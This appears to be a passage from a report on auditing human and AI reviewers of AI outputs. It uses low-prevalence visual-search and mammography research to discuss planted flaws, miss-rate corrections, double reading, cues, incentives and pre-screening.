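Medical researchers have long tested readers on enriched case sets, which contain a larger share of diseased cases than readers see in the clinic. They have also compared the results with the same readers' clinical work, as an auditor would want to do.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and others asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there. Evans and colleagues found the opposite, so an enriched set doesn't always make readers look better than they are.

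Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that expert readers' median sensitivity was slightly higher in a test than in the clinic, but the difference was not significant. Ten readers each reread 200 examinations from their own past work for a screening service in New South Wales. About 10% of the examinations contained a cancer, compared with about 0.7% in ordinary screening. Two earlier studies had found better results in the clinic, and Soh and colleagues suggest this was because readers there had extra help, such as computer-aided diagnosis or ultrasound images.

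Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could explain the improvement without any effect of prevalence. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, so the clinical miss rate for such a set is 50% by design, which is probably much higher than usual. A reader who rereads such a set is likely to find some of the missed cancers. An auditor who retests reviewers on flaws she knows they missed would see the same false improvement.

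The study also shows how slowly known misses accumulate. In New South Wales, two people read each mammogram independently, so one reader's miss can be identified when the other finds the cancer. Even with almost five years of records, Soh and colleagues found fewer than ten misses for five of the ten readers. They didn't count cancers that both readers missed.

#### Different readers or different cases

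The accuracy of medical tests also varies with how common the disease is. Across 6,909 studies from Cochrane reviews, tests detected a larger share of cases where the disease was more common, but they wrongly flagged a larger share of healthy people. A test that detected 80% of cases in the studies with the lowest prevalence would detect about 85% in those with the highest. If it cleared 90% of healthy people at the lowest prevalence, it would clear about 81% at the highest. In an older set of 416 studies, the false alarm rate also rose with prevalence, but the share of cases detected showed no consistent trend.

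Differences between patients are a more likely explanation for this pattern than the low-prevalence effect, which it resembles. The pattern was similar across types of test, including blood tests, which leave less room for a reader's expectations to affect the result. Where disease is common, patients tend to be sicker, and people without the disease may have other conditions that look like it. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed on hospital patients will usually miss more disease when general practitioners use it for screening.

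An auditor faces the same ambiguity when natural flaws become rarer. Planting flaws at two rates shows how much of the change in the miss rate comes from reviewers' behaviour. She can test whether planted flaws differ from natural ones by giving both to an AI reviewer that handles each output in a separate session. The natural flaws for this test are best taken from a thorough check of random outputs, because flaws that reviewers caught are likely to be the easier ones. If the AI reviewer catches 85% of planted flaws but only 50% of natural ones, the planted flaws are too easy.

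Fox and colleagues used planted errors to set the thresholds at which their AI judges flagged a note, but none of these thresholds worked as intended on 261 real notes from commercial products. Each judge read each note separately, so the difference must come from the notes or their errors.

### Signs of a bad audit

Someone who reads an audit without access to the reviewed outputs can still look for the warning signs in the table.

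| Sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers speed up when planting stops | They check less thoroughly in ordinary work | Practice, or shorter outputs |
| False alarms rise and fall with the planting rate | Reviewers' criterion depends on how common flaws are | A change in the AI system or the topics |
| Reviewers find planted flaws much faster than natural ones | Planted flaws are easier to spot or look edited | Planted flaws appear earlier in the document |
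| The report doesn't give the planting rate | Nobody can correct the miss rate for prevalence | An oversight that the auditor can fix |

To check whether reviewers sped up when planting stopped, the auditor should compare the average time they spent on passed outputs before and after the change. Reviewers usually spend longer on outputs they flag, and they flag more when flaws are planted, so their average time over all outputs would fall when planting stops even if they read as carefully as before. If reviewers did speed up, a correction based on false alarms will probably understate their misses.

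She should also compare the same hours of the working day, because reviewers may change pace during a shift. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes research on how radiologists' speed and accuracy change over a reading session. The researchers said adaptation to enriched case sets might explain their results, but they didn't know whether it happens in ordinary practice.

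An audit can still be useful when false alarms change with the planting rate, as long as the auditor reports them, because they can help correct the miss rate. A report that gives one miss rate and omits the false alarms leaves readers without the information for that correction. Even if false alarms stay steady, reviewers may be reading less thoroughly than before.

Comparing how fast reviewers find planted and natural flaws probably understates the difference, because the auditor can time only the natural flaws that reviewers caught, and the hardest ones may be among those they missed.

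If a report doesn't state the planting rate, a reader can calculate it from the number of outputs and the number of planted flaws. Without those counts, a low miss rate means little, because it could come from a batch in which half the outputs were flawed.

### Reading published tests

Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and omissions about as often as factual mistakes. A reader needs to know how many of the drafts contained planted errors to judge what this implies for rarer errors.

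The table shows how the corrected miss rate changes with the slope. The calculations use an assumed miss rate of 70% for physicians in the experiment and extrapolate on the log-odds scale to a setting where 1% of drafts contain an error. The slope of 0.12 comes from mammogram readers, and 0.25 is typical of people searching for tools or weapons in pictures.

| Drafts with an error in the experiment | Missed at 1%, slope of 0.12 | Missed at 1%, slope of 0.25 |
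|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 91% |
| 5% | 76% | 83% |

Physicians might also not change their behaviour at all and still miss about 70% of the errors. Even in the best case, a physician's review isn't enough protection, so the uncertainty about prevalence matters little to a hospital deciding whether to rely on it. The uncertainty would matter much more if physicians had caught 95% of the errors in a batch where half the drafts were flawed.

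Planting flaws can also leave prevalence close to its natural level if natural flaws are common. *To Err Is Human* inserted six errors per paper. Its AI checker had found 263 genuine mistakes in 60 other papers, about 4.4 per paper. If it caught 60% of natural mistakes, as it did of inserted ones, those papers held about seven each. Inserting six more would therefore less than double the number of errors, which would be a small distortion even for human reviewers.

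Each of Litvak's papers contained ten planted errors, and an AI system may search more thoroughly after finding several in the same paper. Testing the systems on papers with only one planted error each would show whether this happens.

Litvak's results also depend on how difficult he made the errors. The models caught nearly every error in his first set, so he made the errors harder, partly by deleting information from the papers. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst made 125, so part of the best system's lead may come from commenting more.

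## Lowering the miss rate when flaws are rare

A corrected miss rate can pass every check and still be too high. The reviewer in the worked example misses 40% of flaws in ordinary work, compared with 20% during the audit. She could return to 20% just by flagging more readily, but somebody would then have to check about 37 false alarms for each extra flaw she caught. Any measure that only loosens her criterion for flagging adds false alarms in this way, while measures that improve her search take more time instead.

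Psychologists usually judge a remedy by whether it closes the gap between miss rates at low and high prevalence, but an employer only needs fewer misses. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video-recording people as they searched improved their detection overall without reducing the low-prevalence effect, a result that might satisfy an employer.

### Making people search for longer

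The simplest remedy is to make people wait before they can answer, but this did not remove the effect in the 2007 baggage searches. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, found that slowing people down largely removed the extra misses in very simple searches, but that the effect was harder to remove in more difficult ones. A delay prevents hasty key presses but does not ensure that people keep searching while they wait.

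In 2010 Kunar and colleagues split a search for a T among Ls into two parts, so that observers had less to look through at a time. Observers saw one side of the display before the other or, in a second experiment, half of the intermixed letters before the rest. Splitting the display didn't reduce their errors, and they still missed more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. A third experiment also let them correct their answers, which made the prevalence effect smaller but did not remove it.

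Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. According to Becker and colleagues, people did not search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect was as large as before.

The equivalents for AI outputs are a timer on the "approve" button, a report split into short pages, and software that flags paragraphs the reviewer scrolled past. These experiments give little reason to expect much from any of them. A stricter rule would make the reviewer enter the source line for every figure. Lijo's AI reviewer missed errors only when it hadn't looked up the relevant line, so such a rule should help an AI reviewer a great deal and might help people too.

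Requiring a minimum time per check can add many hours of work for each extra flaw caught. In Lijo's model, a worker who checks drafts with a flaw rate of 1% spends about 0.8 minutes on each and misses 85% of flaws. If her employer made her check every draft for five minutes, she would miss 37%. Over 1,000 drafts, the rule would add about 70 hours of work and catch about five more flaws, or one for every 14 or 15 extra hours. It is worthwhile only if catching a flaw is worth more than that much of her time.

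### Naming the most suspicious item

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (Taylor and others, 2022) reports three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults. People who searched in the usual way showed strong low-prevalence effects. Others had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even if it contained no target. The researchers detected no low-prevalence effect with these instructions, and people frequently picked the target when there was one.

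One likely reason is that people who must pick an item from every display can't stop early by answering "absent". But an airport that worked this way would have to open every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned in this step.

A reviewer of AI outputs could name the weakest claim in every output, including outputs that seem sound, and a colleague could then check that claim against its source. Looking up a figure leaves less room for a strict criterion than judging a shape on a screen, so the second step might work better than it did for Gillies and Kosovicheva, though these experiments didn't test that. At two minutes per look-up, 10,000 outputs would take 333 hours. The method also doesn't suit omissions, because the reviewer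 can't name a missing claim.

### A second reader

An organisation can also have two people review each output and investigate anything that either of them flags. If their mistakes are independent and each misses 40% of flaws, both will miss only 16%. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, the pair would catch 42 of the 50 flaws instead of 30 and raise about 257 false alarms instead of 129. That is about 11 extra false alarms for each extra flaw, far fewer than the 37 from a looser criterion, but it also takes 10,000 more readings. (A majority vote would waste much of this gain.)

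Experiments on double reading have given mixed results. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* that a second observer reduced misses. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, pairs who searched the same mammogram together in one room became better at telling targets from other items, while pairs who searched separately became more willing to report a target. Becker and colleagues cite the 2007 experiment from Wolfe's laboratory as evidence that double reading doesn't reduce the low-prevalence effect, but Kunar cites it as evidence that it does.

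A second reader helps more when misses are random. Wolfe (2024) found that errors in a search for Ts among Ls were mostly random, even when the letters were more alike. But *Errors in visual search* reports that people tend to miss hard-to-see targets repeatedly. In one condition of the experiments in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw a display twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

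If two reviewers shared blind spots to the same degree, about 30% of flaws would get past both instead of 16%, and the second reviewer would add only five catches. This comparison is rough because the repeat misses were by the same person, and two people may differ more. Subtle flaws in AI outputs are probably more like the hard targets than the easy ones. Giving the reviewers different jobs, such as checking figures and checking citations, should make their blind spots overlap less, but then only one reviewer would look for each kind of flaw.

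### Cues from a computer

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, found that people detected more of the rare cancers when the mark was in the right place. When the mark was in the wrong place, or there was none, their misses rose sharply, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance on the computer.

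In 2022, Kunar tested whether changing the timing of the cue could reduce this drawback. In each of two experiments, 20 students judged 1,000 mammograms per condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. On the 100 images with cancer, the computer marked the cancer in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in 20. It also marked a quarter of the images without cancer.

| Experiment | When the cue appeared | Missed | False alarms |
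|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Students who could ask for the cue did so on only 34% of images, so an optional aid may go mostly unused. Showing the cue after a first answer gave the best results overall. However, students then missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the cue came with the image. Their second answer took half a second on average, so they were not searching again. Kunar acknowledges that the signal detection results are hard to explain, because misses fell without a rise in false alarms but d′ did not improve overall.

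For AI outputs, the equivalent cue is a sentence highlighted by an AI checker. The experiments suggest it is better to hide the highlights until the reviewer has given a first verdict. This order also lets the organisation record which flaws she would have missed without them.

Such cues are less trustworthy when flaws are rare. In Kunar's experiments, about one mark in five was on a cancer. If the same aid checked outputs of which 0.5% were flawed, only about one mark in 84 would be on a flaw, and reviewers would have good reason to ignore the marks. Kunar also cites experiments by Drew and others in which wrong cues did more harm when targets were rare. An AI checker that marks a quarter of sound outputs is therefore of little use when flaws are rare, even if it finds every flaw.

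### Stakes, warnings and rewards

Reviewers should become more willing to flag flaws if missing one matters more to them. Under the formula for the best criterion, the reviewer in the worked example would have to regard a miss as about 12 times as serious as before, relative to a false alarm, to offset a fall in prevalence from 5.5% to 0.5%.

Money can reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment by Navalpakkam and others in which rewarding correct answers and penalising misses made the effect smaller. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, high rewards for finding the rarer targets also weakened it. The reward has to depend on the search itself. In *The Role of Selection History in Low-Prevalence Visual Search* (Smith, 2021), training people to associate a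 feature with a reward made no difference in a later, unrewarded search. Keeping the rare target in working memory did reduce the effect, so it may help to ask reviewers to look for one named kind of flaw at a time.

Kunar and her co-authors tested cheaper incentives in five experiments at 4% prevalence, with 20 people in each group.

| What the experimenters did | Task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
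| Falsely told people that they missed about 40% of cancers and most people missed 20% | Mammograms | Fell | Rose |
| Also falsely told them that they raised too many false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | Rose |
| Asked people to sign a pledge to do their best | Letters | Fell | No reliable change |
| Asked people to sign the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
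| Gave people an emotive text about the harm of missed cancers | Mammograms | Fell | No reliable change |

With groups this small, only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more reach significance, so the "no reliable change" entries could hide moderate effects. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments, and the results for the pledge conflict. False praise had no detectable effect on errors either.

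An employer can't justify lying to reviewers about their work, but after an audit she can show them their real miss rate. True feedback might make them more careful, or it might only make them flag more readily, as the false feedback did. She could also pay a bonus for each confirmed flaw and deduct money for false alarms, so that reviewers don't profit from flagging everything. Professionals who already know the stakes may respond less than students.

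AI reviewers are easier to influence, because their instructions can include the stakes. If Lijo had told his reviewer that an escaped error loses 100 hours instead of 10, a full check would have been worthwhile at any flaw rate above 0.45%, instead of 4.5%. Telling the reviewer to check every line regardless of the flaw rate is even simpler.

### Sending reviewers a richer pile

With all of these measures, flaws remain rare among the outputs reviewers see. Permanently planting flaws would make them more common, and so would an automatic screen that sends reviewers only suspicious outputs. Medicine already uses screening this way to some extent. Wolfe notes that cancer might appear in 0.5% of images in a breast screening programme but is much more common among images referred because a first screening looked suspicious.

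Suppose an AI checker screens the 10,000 outputs and sends the reviewer 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Her pile holds 45 flawed and 995 sound outputs, a prevalence of 4.3%. If her criterion moves by 0.4 with each fivefold change in prevalence, as before, she misses about 22% of the flaws in the pile instead of 40%. The table shows how the outcome depends on the screen, which sends her 10% of the sound outputs in every case.

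| Flaws the screen sends her | Prevalence in her pile | Share of those she misses | Flaws that escape in total, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no screen) | 0.5% | 40% | 20 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 22% | 15 |
| 80% | 3.9% | 23% | 19 |
| 60% | 2.9% | 25% | 27 |

With the best of these screens, she reads about a tenth as many outputs, catches 35 flaws instead of 30, and raises about 44 false alarms instead of 129. But a screen that finds less than about 78% of the flaws gives a worse result than no screen. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* found 60% of inserted errors, which would not be enough here.

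These figures come from signal detection theory, not from an experiment with pre-sorted documents, and they probably overstate the screen's benefit. The sound outputs in the pile are the ones that looked suspicious, so the reviewer will find them harder to tell from flawed ones. If her d′ fell from 2.5 to 2 and her criterion stayed the same, she would miss about 30% of the flaws in the pile, and 18 would escape in total. She could catch some of these by using the time she saves to check more carefully.

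The screen's own misses are difficult to see. With the 90% screen, five flaws sit among 8,960 outputs that nobody reads, about one in 1,800. They may also be of one kind, such as omissions, which AI judges often overlook. An auditor who plants flaws only in the reviewer's pile will measure a miss rate of 22%, when the whole process misses 30%. If the screen sends on a share s of flaws and the reviewer misses a share m of those, the combined miss rate is

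1 − s(1 − m)

The auditor can measure both s and m by planting flaws in outputs before they go through the screen. Prevalence doesn't affect a screen that handles each output separately, so she can measure s in a separate run with as many planted flaws as she likes. She needs a low planting rate only when measuring m.

### Measuring again after a change

Every measure in this section changes the reviewer's criterion, her thoroughness or the prevalence she meets, so a miss rate measured before the change no longer applies. For example, if the owner introduces the 90% screen but keeps using the old catch rate of 60%, his estimate will be wrong. The reviewer now catches 35 natural flaws. Dividing 35 by 0.6 gives an estimated 58 flaws, so the owner wrongly concludes that the AI system has got worse and that 23 flaws escaped. There were still 50 flaws, and 15 escaped.

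The old corrections also stop being valid when the review process changes. The method based on false alarms assumes that sound outputs look as suspicious as they did in the audit, but adding a screen makes that false. Adding a second reader or a cue may change the slope that relates misses to prevalence.

The owner can test a new procedure by randomly assigning each week to the new or old procedure and keeping the planting rate equally low throughout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 40% to 20%, she needs about 80 planted flaws under each procedure. For a drop from 40% to 30%, she needs about 350 under each.

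She should repeat the measurement a few months later, because reviewers may stop noticing a warning they read every morning. Kunar and her co-authors measured the effect of their emotive text over just 500 images.
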